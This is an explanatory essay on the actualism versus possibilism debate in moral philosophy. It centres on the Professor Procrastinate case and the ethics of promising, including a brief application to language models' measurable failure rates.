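# Actualism, possibilism and whether an unreliable agent should make promises

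## What is the problem with a promise its maker will probably break?

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in moral philosophy about whether an agent's own future failings bear on what it ought to do now. The case they divide over goes by the name of Professor Procrastinate. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper, which the student will soon present as a job talk. Three things could follow, from best to worst:

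1. Procrastinate accepts and writes the review. The student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. Procrastinate declines. The student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and receives a second-rate offer.
3. Procrastinate accepts and never writes the review. The student gets no offer.

The case is hard because she can write the review, but if she accepts, she won't write it. Possibilists say she ought to accept, and actualists say she ought to decline.

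PhilPapers' index page *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* says that someone "can" do a later act if there is a sequence of intentions open to her such that she would do the act if her intentions followed it. Procrastinate can write in this sense, because she would only have to sit down meaning to write and keep meaning to. Baker's *Knowing Yourself* says the professor has a vice, not a compulsion. That she won't write is an equally firm fact, and it concerns what she would freely do. Such facts can also stem from ignorance, clumsiness or an inability to grasp what the later act involves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) attributes most of the disagreement to those that stem from flawed character.

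Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, gave the original version of the case in 1978. Many later writers use Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, which made the case famous. In their version, the professor could review a friend's new book. The friend is a clear thinker but a murky writer, so the professor would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. The worst result would be no review at all.

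Cases with this structure predate the professor example. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Suppose the best thing Tom can do is both A and B. Then he ought to do both, so he ought to do A and he ought to do B. But on the utilitarian principle, as Castañeda stated it, Tom ought to do an act only if it brings about more good than any alternative. So A would have to do more good than B, and B more good than A. One reply was to assign each act a time and say that each is the best act available at that time. Harold Zellner answered that reply in 1972 with a case. Tom could drive to campus and teach his class, which would be best. Lending his car to two people for a date would be second best. But if he drove to campus, he would skip the class, which would be worst of all. So driving to campus is part of the best plan open to him but would lead to the worst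 result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the present debate to cases with this structure.

Unlike Tom's drive to campus, Procrastinate's "yes" is a promise, which changes what is at stake if the decision is wrong.

### What a promise does

A promise creates an obligation where there may have been none. The person who makes it is the promisor, and the person who receives it is the promisee. Everyone has a duty not to injure the student or anybody else, but Procrastinate would owe the duty to review the paper to this student in particular, and only because she chose to take it on. A few words and an intention would turn an optional act into a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Hume's complaint that this is among the most mysterious operations imaginable, comparable to transubstantiation.

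A promise can make an act required even if it would otherwise have been wrong, not just optional. Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, describes a dean who wants to hire a new head for the chemistry department. The candidate will come only if she can hire three more people, so the dean promises her the posts. English and History need them more, and it would have been wrong to give them to Chemistry without the promise, but now the dean apparently ought to do so. Weightier considerations can still override a promise, as when later budget cuts mean that the dean can keep a promise to refurbish a language laboratory only by laying off six secretaries.

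A promise also invites the promisee to rely on it. This is Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of what promising is, and by relying she means planning around the promised act, not just believing it will happen. A promise generally takes effect only if the promisee accepts it, or at least doesn't turn it down. The promisee can later release the promisor, but the promisor can't release herself. If Procrastinate realises after a week that she isn't going to write the review, she can admit this and ask the student to release her. The student may well agree, but will still have a week less before the job talk.

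Philosophers disagree about why promises create obligations. Some hold that people can bind themselves simply by saying so, because this power is valuable to have. Others ground the obligation in a useful social practice that it would be unfair to exploit, in the expectations that a promise raises, or in a commitment that the two parties make jointly. If promises bind because they raise expectations, then someone notorious for breaking her word raises none, and it seems to follow that her promises don't bind her. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* treats this as a serious failing in expectation theories, since a bad reputation would then become an excuse. It proposes instead that a promise expresses a resolution, meaning an intention firm enough to survive temptation and better offers, and that expressing it publicly binds the speaker whether or not anyone believes her. One can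 doubt that theory and still accept that a notorious promise-breaker is bound by her promises. Procrastinate, for example, is still obliged to do the review even though her whole department knows she is unreliable.

### Why a broken promise can be worse than a refusal

Procrastinate writes nothing in both the second outcome and the third. Nearly all of the difference between them is that the student asks somebody else after hearing "no", but stops asking after hearing "yes" and so loses the job offer.

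So the size of the harm depends on how the promisee responds. Had the student quietly lined up a second reader in case the professor let them down, the broken promise would have left them roughly where a refusal would have. The damage grows when other help disappears quickly, when the promisee can't see that nothing is happening, and when the promisor sounds sure. (This gives a promise an awkward property. The more convincing it is, the more good it does if the promisor keeps it, and the more harm if she doesn't.)

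Breaking the promise also wrongs the student, apart from any loss it causes. The theories disagree again about whether there can be such a wrong without a loss. Thomson thinks the promisee must have lost something. T. M. Scanlon, who grounds promises in the assurance they give, thinks it is enough that the promisee reasonably came to believe in the promise and was let down. Suppose the committee was so impressed by the student that it made a first-rate offer anyway. Scanlon can still say that Procrastinate wronged the student, and I doubt many students would disagree.

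Liberman argues in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* that someone who promises without enough commitment is more likely to break the promise, and so to harm the promisee and fail in her own obligation. Liberman adds that such a promise is disrespectful even if it turns out well, because the promisor has not taken seriously the special relationship she entered. Refusing to promise carries none of these risks, because it creates no obligation that she could break.

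Smith's argument further supports refusing to promise. Suppose a dean wants to find her cousin a job. Giving money to Classics, which would hire the cousin, would be wrong because other departments need it more. So she promises the money to Classics, and now she has a duty to hand it over. If keeping a promise were good in itself, people could gain moral credit for bad acts by promising to do them. Smith concludes that moral rules avoid this problem only if they give no moral value to keeping promises. If that is right, and breaking a promise still counts against the person who breaks it, then the first outcome in Procrastinate's case is best because of the review and the job it leads to. The kept promise adds no value to that outcome, but the broken promise makes the third outcome worse.

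Refusing to promise has downsides too, and Procrastinate's case would be easy without them. A professor who always declines never lets a student down, but her students always get the second-rate offer. Promises exist because people can do more together when they can count on one another, and an agent that never makes promises gives up that benefit.

### What the agent knows about itself

"Ought" has an objective and a subjective sense. What an agent *objectively* ought to do depends on all the relevant facts, including those it cannot know, while what it *subjectively* ought to do depends on its evidence. Smith applies the distinction to someone who promises in good faith to do something that turns out to be wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Making the promise was objectively wrong but subjectively right, and the person who made it deserves no blame for doing so.

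Discussions of Procrastinate mostly concern the objective ought. Baker removes the difference between what the professor objectively ought to do and what she ought to do given her evidence by assuming that she knows every relevant fact, including that she won't write the review. In ordinary life the two can easily differ. Suppose she has missed every deadline for ten years, but this month a conference will be cancelled, and she would use the free week to write the review if she accepted. Actualists and possibilists can then agree that she objectively ought to accept, even though her evidence suggests she will miss another deadline.

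Under a further principle, "ought implies can", an agent can be obligated to do only what it is able to do. This does not release Procrastinate from her obligation, because she is able to write the review. Baker has the possibilist reply, "No one ever said ought implies is likely to."

She can still estimate how likely she is to do it. An agent's *failure rate* is the share of commitments of a given kind that the agent does not keep. If Procrastinate has agreed to twenty reviews and written five, her failure rate for reviews is 75 percent. The kind of commitment matters because she may be hopeless with book reviews but quite dependable with two-page reference letters, and a combined rate would describe neither. A failure rate is only evidence of what will happen this time, so it bears first of all on what she subjectively ought to do.

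Language models raise the same problem, but their chance of failure is unusually easy to measure. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes its reply a fragment at a time, usually picking each fragment by a weighted random draw from the likely continuations. If it is asked twice to repair the same piece of software, it may succeed once and fail once. Before anyone depends on the model, its developer can give it that task two hundred times and count the failures, which nobody could do with a professor asked to write a review. If thirty attempts fail, the failure rate on that task is about 15 percent. This estimate is only useful to the extent that the test resembles what users later ask for, but it is available before the model tells anyone "I'll fix this for you".

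People disagree about whether a language model can make a genuine promise. Many theories of promising require an intention to bind oneself, or at least a resolution that the promise expresses, and it is disputed whether these systems have either. The dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because a user who reads "I'll fix this for you" will stop looking for other help either way. Claims about what the system ought to say apply to the system itself if it can make promises, and to whoever deploys it if it can't.

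### Making a promise, making it honestly, and keeping it

A promise like Procrastinate's raises three questions that are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether to make it, whether making it is honest, and whether to keep it once made.

A dishonest promise can be the right one to make. In an example of Liberman's, a contract killer comes to your door looking for your neighbour and will leave only if you promise to call when the neighbour gets home. You should promise, even though you don't intend to call. The promise is defective because it deceives, but the reason to make it is to save a life, which has nothing to do with the standards for promising well. An honest promise can also be a mistake. A professor who fully and reasonably expects to write the review might still do better to decline if the colleague next door knows the subject and would write a better one.

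Whether someone should make a promise is also a separate question from whether they should keep it. Smith imagines an undercover police officer who promises a Mafia boss to kill a rival for money, where the payment is the evidence that will convict the boss. It is permissible to make that promise, but keeping it would be murder. Conversely, even if Procrastinate should have declined to write the review, she ought to write it once she has accepted.

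Most philosophical work on promises concerns why they bind and what can excuse breaking them. Liberman assumes that people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal, and asks when they may make them. Procrastinate's difficulty is also about whether to make a promise, and it arose when the student asked her to review the paper. By the time the deadline approaches, she knows that she ought to review it.

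## Should an agent's own expected failures count in what it ought to do?

The debate over Procrastinate grew out of a puzzle in logic. Castañeda's argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself depends on the principle that if someone ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B. Few people would think to question this principle, which logicians express by saying that "ought" distributes through conjunction. With O standing for "ought", O(A & B) implies O(A) & O(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a teacher who, on a warm day, ought to open the classroom window to let in air and shut the door to keep out noise. Castañeda's reasoning then implies that opening the window is both better and worse than shutting the door.

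Lars Bergström replied that the two acts aren't alternatives, because the teacher can do both, and that the test should compare only acts that exclude each other. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal gave the reply that assigns each act a time. They also proposed that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to a set of acts that would do the most good of any set the agent could perform. They were therefore the first defenders of possibilism, though neither used the word.

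Zellner's case of Tom, who would drive to campus and then skip his class, defeats the attempt to rescue utilitarianism by specifying times. The distribution principle implies that Tom ought to drive, since driving is part of his best plan. The utilitarian test implies that he has no obligation to drive, since lending out his car would do more good. Zellner concluded that the utilitarian principle had to be rejected because it conflicts with the general rule that if doing A entails doing B, then anyone who ought to do A ought to do B. As Cohen and Timmerman note in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, this rule implies the distribution principle, since doing both A and B entails doing A.

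Procrastinate is in Tom's position. Three claims about her all look plausible:

- She ought to accept and write the review, because that is the best thing she can do.
- She ought not to accept, because accepting would lead to the worst result.
- If she ought to accept and write the review, then she ought to accept.

Together they imply that she both ought and ought not to accept. Possibilists deny that she ought not to accept. Actualists disagree about which claim to reject. Goldman (1976), who now publishes as Holly Smith, defended principles in her first paper on the subject, *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, on which it is false that Procrastinate ought to accept and write. Jordan Howard Sobel independently reached a similar view the same year. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, held that Procrastinate ought to accept and write but also ought not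 to accept, so they rejected the distribution principle.

### The two views stated exactly

Stating either view exactly requires two times, one for the "ought" and one for the act. Goldman imagines that she has promised to give her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday but arrives without one. She can't hand over a list then, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that she ought to. Yet she did something wrong, because on Tuesday night she could still have written the list. Goldman therefore says that, as of Tuesday, she ought to give the students a list on Wednesday.

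With the dates in place, the standard definition of possibilism is this:

> As of now, an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then and it is part of the best course of action she could carry out from that time until her last act.

The possibilist ranks whole courses of action, picks the best, and requires every act in it. If two courses tie for best, the agent ought to do whatever both contain and may choose between them on the rest. Fred Feldman puts the same idea in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go. On his version, an agent ought to see to it that something happens if it happens in some world she can still bring about, and that world is better than every world she can still bring about in which it doesn't happen. Michael Zimmerman uses the first, simpler formula. Patricia Greenspan gave no formal definition and defended possibilism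 by arguing against Goldman.

Procrastinate can accept and write, accept and not write, or decline. The best option is to accept and write, which includes accepting, so she ought to accept. This derivation doesn't use the fact that she won't write.

Actualists look at what would follow each act:

> As of now, an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did any alternative at that time.

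If Procrastinate accepted, she wouldn't write the review, and the student would get no offer. If she declined, the student would get a second-rate offer. A second-rate offer is better than none, so she ought to decline.

Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. Any other numbers in the same order would lead to the same verdicts.

| Her answer today | Best that could follow | What would follow |
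|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 6 | 6 |

Possibilists compare the numbers in the middle column, and actualists compare those in the right column. Both accept all the numbers, and they agree about what Procrastinate can do and what she would do. They disagree only about which of these facts settles what she ought to do.

The simple definition of actualism, though, implies that Procrastinate ought to do two things she can't do together. It implies that she ought to decline, but also that she ought to accept and write, because she can do that and the result would be better than anything else in the table. Goldman avoids this by assessing acts in order. The agent first considers what she can do immediately, and ought to do whichever act would in fact lead to the best sequence. She then chooses in the same way among only the acts that would be open to her after that one.

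Goldman's main example is a faculty member, Jones, who is deciding whether to go to the office or stay at home. The best thing she could do is go in, attend a faculty meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement the college ought to have. But nobody has told her the requirement is on the agenda. If she went in, she would skip the meeting, talk to a student who needs psychiatric help, wrongly suspect him of faking, and talk him out of seeking it. He would eventually have a breakdown. If she stayed at home, she would prepare her lectures. On Goldman's procedure, Jones ought to stay at home, then do her research, then write up her notes. Voting is never assessed, because she could vote only after going to the office, which she ought not to do.

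If Jones goes to the office anyway, she ought from then on to attend the meeting, because that would now lead to better results than talking to the student. Likewise, actualists hold that Procrastinate ought to decline today, but that if she accepts, she ought then to keep her promise and write the review.

Neither view depends on utilitarianism, although the debate began there. Goldman lets the value of a course of action depend on whether it involves keeping a promise or telling a lie, as well as on how much happiness it produces. Anyone who thinks there is some reason to bring about good results must decide whether to count an agent's own later failures among those results.

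### Objections to possibilism

Possibilists tell Procrastinate to do something that would lead to the worst result available to her. That may seem tolerable when a job offer is at stake. Woodard's *What's wrong with possibilism* (2009) describes a case with more at stake, in which a man is asked to help at a charity event. If he says yes, he won't help, although he could, and the charity will close, causing enormous harm. If he says no, the charity will survive. Possibilists say he ought to accept, and would say so however great the harm.

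Greenspan and Zimmerman answer by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and therefore to accept. She also has a conditional obligation: *given* that she won't write, she ought to decline. The possibilist denies that this obligation and the fact that she won't write together imply an unconditional obligation to decline, because writing is still up to her. Similarly, if a burglar is going to break in, he ought to do it without waking the children, but even a burglar who is set on breaking in has an unconditional duty to stay out, not to break in quietly.

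This explains why declining looks sensible even to people with possibilist sympathies. It is less help to Procrastinate, who has to give the student an answer today. Possibilists hold that she ought, unconditionally, to say "yes", but that answer is good for the student only if Procrastinate then writes the review, which she won't.

Woodard considers a further reply on the possibilist's behalf. Perhaps the man's expected failure matters, but only to which of his acts is wrong. If he accepts and then stays at home, he acts wrongly in staying at home, not in accepting. Woodard thinks this is a good reply but offers two comparisons to challenge it.

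In one example, only the agent's own interests are at stake. Someone is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket. Flying would be best for him, and he could board the plane, but if he bought the ticket, he wouldn't board. This surely bears on whether he should buy it. In an earlier example from Goldman, a woman's doctor recommends a diaphragm over the contraceptive pill, but she knows she sometimes won't bother with the diaphragm, so she chooses the pill. Goldman finds this perfectly rational and sees no reason why moral reasoning should work differently.

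Zimmerman denies that possibilists treat prudence and morality differently. He says that both depend on what the agent can control. The traveller can board the plane, so prudence requires him to buy the ticket and board, and therefore to buy the ticket. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means accepting the verdict that Woodard found so hard to believe. Possibilists aren't alone in accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theorists of rational choice have long disputed whether a rational agent should settle for a worse plan because a better one will later look unattractive, and that intuitions about such cases are mixed at best.

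Woodard's other comparison is with cases where someone other than the agent fails. Rule consequentialists hold that people ought to follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them, so they may ask someone to do his part even when he knows that others won't do theirs. But all the leading versions of this view allow exceptions to avert a disaster, whereas possibilists allow none when the person who won't do his part is the agent himself.

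Woodard thinks this rigidity comes from framing the debate in terms of obligations, and proposes talking about reasons instead. One kind of reason for an act is what it would lead to, and another is that it is part of the best pattern of action available. Nearly everyone counts the first kind. Possibilists count it when the act would affect other people's behaviour or the rest of the world, but disregard it completely when it concerns the agent's own later acts. Woodard calls this gratuitous, because someone who counts the second kind of reason could count the first as well. Procrastinate would then have some reason to accept, and her expected failure would give her a reason to decline that might outweigh it. Woodard leaves open whether being part of a good pattern ever gives someone a reason and, if it does, how that reason interacts with others.

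#### Advice, and who controls the later act

A friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell her to decline. Goldman defends actualism by appealing to this sort of advice. You might tell a politically radical friend to turn down a job at a university whose social climate would make him a conservative elitist. If you were offered the same job and were just as susceptible, it would be irresponsible to ignore your own susceptibility.

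Feldman replies that good advice can be false. An adviser, like everyone else, ought to do the best she can, and sometimes that means saying something untrue. In his example, a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. The child ought to turn right, so the adults should tell him to turn left.

The example does show that what an adviser should say can differ from what the listener ought to do. But false advice gets the child to turn right, which is what he ought to do, while advice to decline gets Procrastinate to do something possibilists regard as wrong. And if she is deciding alone, no one can steer her with a useful falsehood, and she still has to decide whether to use what she knows about herself.

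A possibilist can say that Procrastinate can simply write the review, whereas her friend can't write it for her or make her write it, and so has to plan around her failure. Goldman replies that nobody has direct control over her own future acts. You can decide today not to read confidential letters about yourself, but you may change your mind when you find them on a desk. What you do now can affect your later acts only by helping to cause them, which is also how you affect what your colleagues do. So a person who can't resist reading confidential letters about herself should keep away from them, just as a sensible person doesn't leave confidential letters where students might read them.

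Both sides are right about the facts. Procrastinate can't write next week's review today, and next week she will be able to write it herself, which no colleague could do for her. They disagree about whether what she ought to do today depends only on the control she has today or on all the control she will ever have.

### Objections to actualism

Suppose Procrastinate has a colleague with the same expertise and the same free week, but who does what she says she will. Actualists hold that the colleague ought to accept and that Procrastinate ought to decline. So on their view, Procrastinate has less to do only because she is worse at doing what she should. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism* (2016), object that people shouldn't get out of doing good things just because they are disposed to do bad ones.

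Goldman replies that her principles don't allow agents to accept their characters as they are. An agent's weakness limits what she ought to do only while she can't do anything about it, and if an act available now would improve her character and so lead to better conduct later, that counts in its favour. Goldman describes a student from a conservative small town who doubts the values she grew up with but can't change them just by deciding to. If attending a large liberal university would change them for the better, she ought to go there rather than to the small religious college her parents prefer. By the same reasoning, Procrastinate ought to decline this review and do whatever would make her more reliable with the next one.

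A person can do everything she ought to do and still have a defective character. Suppose Goldman has promised to return her students' graded papers on Wednesday. On Tuesday afternoon she can carry home either the papers or some books. If she took the papers, their poor quality would discourage her, and she would give up and watch television. If she took the books, she would spend the evening on useful research. According to her principles, she ought to take the books. Even if she does, her character is defective, because character includes what a person would do in other circumstances, and she would have neglected the papers if she had taken them home.

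The example raises a further problem, because the teacher promised to return those papers. If she ought to take the books, Goldman's principles imply that, as of Tuesday, it would be wrong for her to return the papers on Wednesday. Yet surely she is obligated to return them. Goldman agrees, and concludes that a person can be obligated to do something other than what she ought to do. Obligations in the strict sense are like the duties of a job. A security guard has a duty to check the back entrance at eleven o'clock, even on a night when he ought to be catching a burglar at the front. Similarly, a promisor can remain bound to her promisee even when, because of her own failings, she ought to do something else. Goldman doesn't explain how the two notions are related, but without some such distinction an actualist would have to say that students lose their claim on a teacher if she becomes lazy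 enough.

The editors of the journal that published Goldman's paper suggested a harder case. Suppose the agent wouldn't grade the papers simply because she has already decided not to. It would be outrageous for her to justify taking the books home by saying that she won't do the grading anyway. Goldman answers by extending her principles to decisions. If resolving now to grade the papers would lead the agent to grade them, she ought to resolve to do so, take the papers home and grade them. Under Goldman's principles, she should take the books only if she has no further chance to decide otherwise. Goldman adds that noticing what she is likely to do may shame the agent into doing better, which would make the prediction false. With this extension, an actualist can excuse only those failures that no decision available now would prevent. There are far fewer of these than the simple definition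 suggested, and they may or may not include Procrastinate's.

Possibilists, too, can be lenient towards bad character. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. The best thing he could do tomorrow is give his spare money to charity, and this would be equally good whichever way he spent tonight. But he will give the money only if he reads Singer; if he plays games, he will spend it on more games. Possibilists let him play, because playing and then giving is as good as reading and then giving. Actualists require him to read, because he would then give.

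Some readers of Goldman also found it incoherent to treat the same act as both settled and open. Procrastinate takes it as a fact that she won't write the review when she decides whether to accept, but treats writing it as a choice when she decides whether to write. Goldman replies that we do the same whenever two people are involved. If two cars are about to collide and one driver will swerve to the right, the other should take that as given, even though the first still has to choose whether to swerve. This makes the practice familiar, but a possibilist will reply that a driver has no control over the other car, whereas Procrastinate herself decides whether to write the review.

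#### Killing one to avoid killing more

If actualists count future misdeeds as results to avoid, they may have to recommend a misdeed now to prevent them. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills someone today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists seem committed to saying that he ought to kill someone today, even though only his own will prevents him from killing nobody at all.

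Goldman considered a similar case in 1976. A man is robbing an old woman's pawnshop when a family of six comes in. If he doesn't murder the woman at once, she will call for help, the family will respond, and he will murder all six. Goldman notes that her principles can't be applied to the case without a theory of how bad each act is. He ought not to kill the woman if a murder now is infinitely bad and a future murder only finitely bad. She concedes that such a theory may look artificial, and she doesn't rely on it.

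Her main reply is to accept the verdict, because she thinks that, given the facts, murdering the woman is the best resolution of a hard case. She suspects that people who recoil are thinking of what he subjectively ought to do, since from his perspective he would be weighing a certain murder now against murders that are only probable. She also asks whether he should knock the woman unconscious if that would save the family. Few people would deny that he should. If he should, the murders he would otherwise commit must count in favour of knocking her unconscious, and it would be odd if they didn't count at all in favour of killing her.

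The comparison with the blow shows that the later murders count for something, but not that they count enough to justify killing the woman. Someone could agree that the robber should knock her out to stop himself from killing six people, and still hold that he may not kill her for that purpose, because killing is too serious a wrong to commit as a precaution against one's own later wrongs. The case is no easier for possibilists, who say that he ought to spare her as part of a course in which he kills nobody. If he spares her and then acts as the story says he will, six people die.

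Procrastinate's case lacks what makes these examples so disturbing, because she can avoid breaking a promise just by declining a request, which a person is normally free to do. One can therefore accept that a professor may say no as a precaution without accepting that a murderer may kill as a precaution.

### An "ought" for each set of options

Jackson and Pargetter offer a version of actualism that keeps more of possibilism. A passage in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, shows that they separate deciding how good each option is from deciding which options to compare. They are actualists about how good an option is, holding that its value is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it. They say that which options to compare depends on the question being asked.

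Whether Procrastinate ought to accept depends on how accepting compares with declining, which is what she would do instead. With the values used earlier, accepting scores 0, because she would not then write, and declining scores 6, so she ought not to accept. What she ought to do between now and the deadline depends on how the full courses of action open to her compare. Accepting and writing scores 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0, so she ought to accept and write.

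Under these two verdicts, she ought to decline and also ought to do something that begins with accepting. Jackson and Pargetter insist that a moral theory must always leave people some way of doing all that they ought, so this would refute their own theory if it left her bound to fail.

Their answer, which the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes at length, is that Procrastinate can do everything she ought. She ought to decline because she wouldn't write if she accepted. If she does accept and then writes, it was never true that she wouldn't write if she accepted, so it was never true that she ought to decline. She has done the best thing open to her and violated no obligation. The two verdicts are both true only because she isn't going to do what she should, and she can make one of them false.

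This also gives Jackson and Pargetter a partial answer to the complaint that actualists excuse people with bad characters. They agree with possibilists that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, so if she declines, she has failed to do something she ought to have done. Goldman's 1976 principles don't allow that criticism, since they imply that Procrastinate does exactly what she ought to do when she declines.

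#### What it costs

Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but deny that she ought to accept. On their view, then, "ought" does not distribute through conjunction, which is the principle that began the debate. The more general rule that Zellner relied on fails too, because accepting and writing entails accepting.

Jackson and Pargetter's view has a real drawback. People usually work out what to do by settling on a plan and then inferring that they ought to take each step in it. On this view that inference is unsafe, because if someone would abandon the plan halfway, the first step may be one she ought not to take. Even if she knows she ought to carry out the whole plan, she has to check separately what would happen after the first step. An actualist may answer that relying on this inference is exactly the mistake Procrastinate would make by accepting, and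 that we should reject a logic that permits it. A possibilist will say that the inference is sound and that the fault is Procrastinate's for not following through.

Goldman's procedure preserves more, including a principle about necessary means. If someone ought, as of now, to do a later act, and an earlier act is causally necessary for it, then she ought, as of now, to do the earlier act too. The principle holds because the procedure never requires a later act without first requiring the acts that lead up to it. Goldman denies that Procrastinate ought, as of today, to accept and write, so the principle doesn't imply that Procrastinate ought to accept. She still has trouble with the distribution principle itself, because a long act made up of several shorter ones may come out best even though its first part, taken alone, does not. She is very suspicious of the distribution principle, but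 would rather fix the problem by restricting her theory to acts of a certain length.

Choosing the options to suit the question also produces some strange answers. Suppose a man could go to work, which would be best, gamble at home, which would be worse, or kill someone at home, which would be worst of all. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. When asked whether he ought to gamble, Jackson and Pargetter compare gambling with what he would do instead, so their view implies that he ought to. Ralph Wedgwood objects that he surely ought not to gamble, because he could go to work. Philosophers call this the lumping problem, because going to work and killing someone are lumped together as "not gambling". Jackson and Pargetter can reply that when the question is what the man ought to do, given all three options, the answer is that he ought to go to work.

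*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* treats that disagreement as merely verbal. Everyone agrees that gambling is better than killing and that working is better than either, so the only open question is which comparison the English question "Ought he to gamble?" expresses. That seems right about the gambler, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to the disagreement with possibilists over Procrastinate, because they deny that accepting is worse than declining in the sense that matters for what she ought to do.

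Jackson and Pargetter's account of how she could do everything she ought has a further weakness. It works only if her failure is a definite fact about what would happen. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* considers the case where we can say only that she is overwhelmingly likely to fail. Suppose she accepts and, against the odds, writes the review. She was still overwhelmingly likely not to, so the reason for declining remains. If that likelihood meant that she ought to decline, then by accepting she failed to do something she ought to have done. She can no longer satisfy both verdicts, even by doing the best thing open to her.

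The post's solution is to drop the claim that Procrastinate ought to accept and write. Nobody can perform a sequence of acts all at once. She can only say yes or no now, and write or not write later, so reasons apply to each act as it comes up. Although it would be desirable for her to accept and then write, she has decisive reason to decline. This gives up the part of Jackson and Pargetter's view that was meant to reassure possibilists, and returns to something close to Goldman's position. The change makes no difference to the student, because Jackson and Pargetter also think that Procrastinate ought to say no when he asks her.

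## Does it matter what the agent can make sure of now?

In the story of Professor Procrastinate, she won't write the review if she accepts, but the story leaves open the important question of whether anything she could decide today would change that.

She might be *weak-willed*. She could accept this afternoon fully intending to write the review, and next week she would put it off anyway. She will be able to write it then, but no resolution she forms today would last long enough to make her do it.

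Or she might be *insincere*. If she accepts, she will do so while planning to let the student down. But if she decided now to accept and write, she would do both, so her present plan is the only obstacle.

Possibilists tell both professors to accept, and simple actualists tell both to decline. *Securitists* hold that an agent's options are only the courses of action it can now make sure of, so they treat the two professors differently. Suppose again that a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. The weak-willed professor can get 6 by declining or 0 by accepting, so she ought to decline. The insincere professor can also get 10, by deciding now to accept and write, so she ought to do that.

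| | Weak-willed professor | Insincere professor |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept |

Securitists tell the professor with the worse intentions to accept and to drop her plan, which she can do right now. Their advice may look odd if it is taken to mean that she should accept and carry on with the plan.

### The driver in the tunnel

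Goldman moved towards this view in 1978, two years after her first paper, because of a case in which everything happens at once. A driver is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, though less so if she accelerated as she did it. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks her four options:

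| | Doesn't accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in her lane | Best | Worst: she hits the truck |
| Changes lanes | Third best | Second best |

In fact she is going to change lanes without accelerating, which is the third-best option. Given that she is changing lanes, she should accelerate, because that would be the second-best option. Given that she isn't accelerating, she should stay in her lane, because that would be the best option. So she should accelerate and she should stay in her lane, but if she does both she hits the truck.

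Each step takes as given something the driver is freely doing at that moment. Goldman concluded that we should work out what someone ought to do by comparing the complete combinations of things she could do at that moment, without taking any of them as given. The best combination for the driver is clearly to stay in her lane without accelerating. If she did that, she wouldn't be changing lanes, so the argument for accelerating would no longer apply.

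An actualist can't avoid this problem by assessing decisions instead of outward acts. If the insincere professor decided to accept, she would decide to accept and not write. Deciding to accept therefore looks like a mistake. Yet the best decision open to her is to accept *and* write, and she can't make that decision without deciding to accept.

Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, extends the lesson to intentions. Dr Singh has two drugs and a patient who is a former lover. Both drugs together would cure him, either one alone would kill him, and with neither he would live on in permanent pain. She is about to form the intention to kill him with drug A alone. If we take that intention as given, she shouldn't give him A, because without it he would at least live. But if she responded properly to her reasons, she would intend to cure him and give him both. Portmore argues that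 she has as much control over which intention she forms as over which drugs she injects, so we shouldn't take either as given. She ought to give him both drugs, and therefore ought to give him A.

All this concerns what an agent does at a single moment, but the review isn't due until next week. Goldman originally held that an agent can do a later act if each step towards it would be open to her when the time came. In 1978 Goldman adopted a stricter test, on which an agent can now do a later act only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Goldman saw no point in assessing any wider range of acts, because the agent couldn't make practical use of being told to do them. On the stricter test, the weak-willed professor can't, as of today, accept and write the review.

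### Portmore's test

Goldman's test depends on what the agent would do if she wanted something, and some philosophers object that people don't directly control what they want. Portmore's 2011 version of securitism includes a more careful test. In plain words, a later act is *securable* for an agent now if three things are true:

1. There is some intention, together with some set of beliefs, desires and other attitudes, such that if she had them now she would go on to do the act.
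2. She is capable of having them.
3. She would have them if she knew all the relevant facts and responded to those facts as she should.

An act can be securable through an intention to do something else. A new student can't yet intend to write a particular chapter of her dissertation, because she hasn't studied the idea it will discuss. Earning the doctorate may still be securable for her if something she can intend now would lead to her earning it.

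The third condition rules out getting good behaviour by bad means. Suppose that at two o'clock Doug could make sure of eating a healthy dinner at six only by convincing himself that his life depended on it. He has no good reason to believe this, so the dinner isn't securable for him at two, and he has no obligation at two to eat it.

Portmore then ranks the complete courses of action that pass the test. An act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course. Portmore thus keeps the inference that Jackson and Pargetter gave up, so if the insincere professor ought to accept and write, she ought to accept. The weak-willed professor has no obligation today to accept and write, so securitists can tell her to decline without contradicting themselves.

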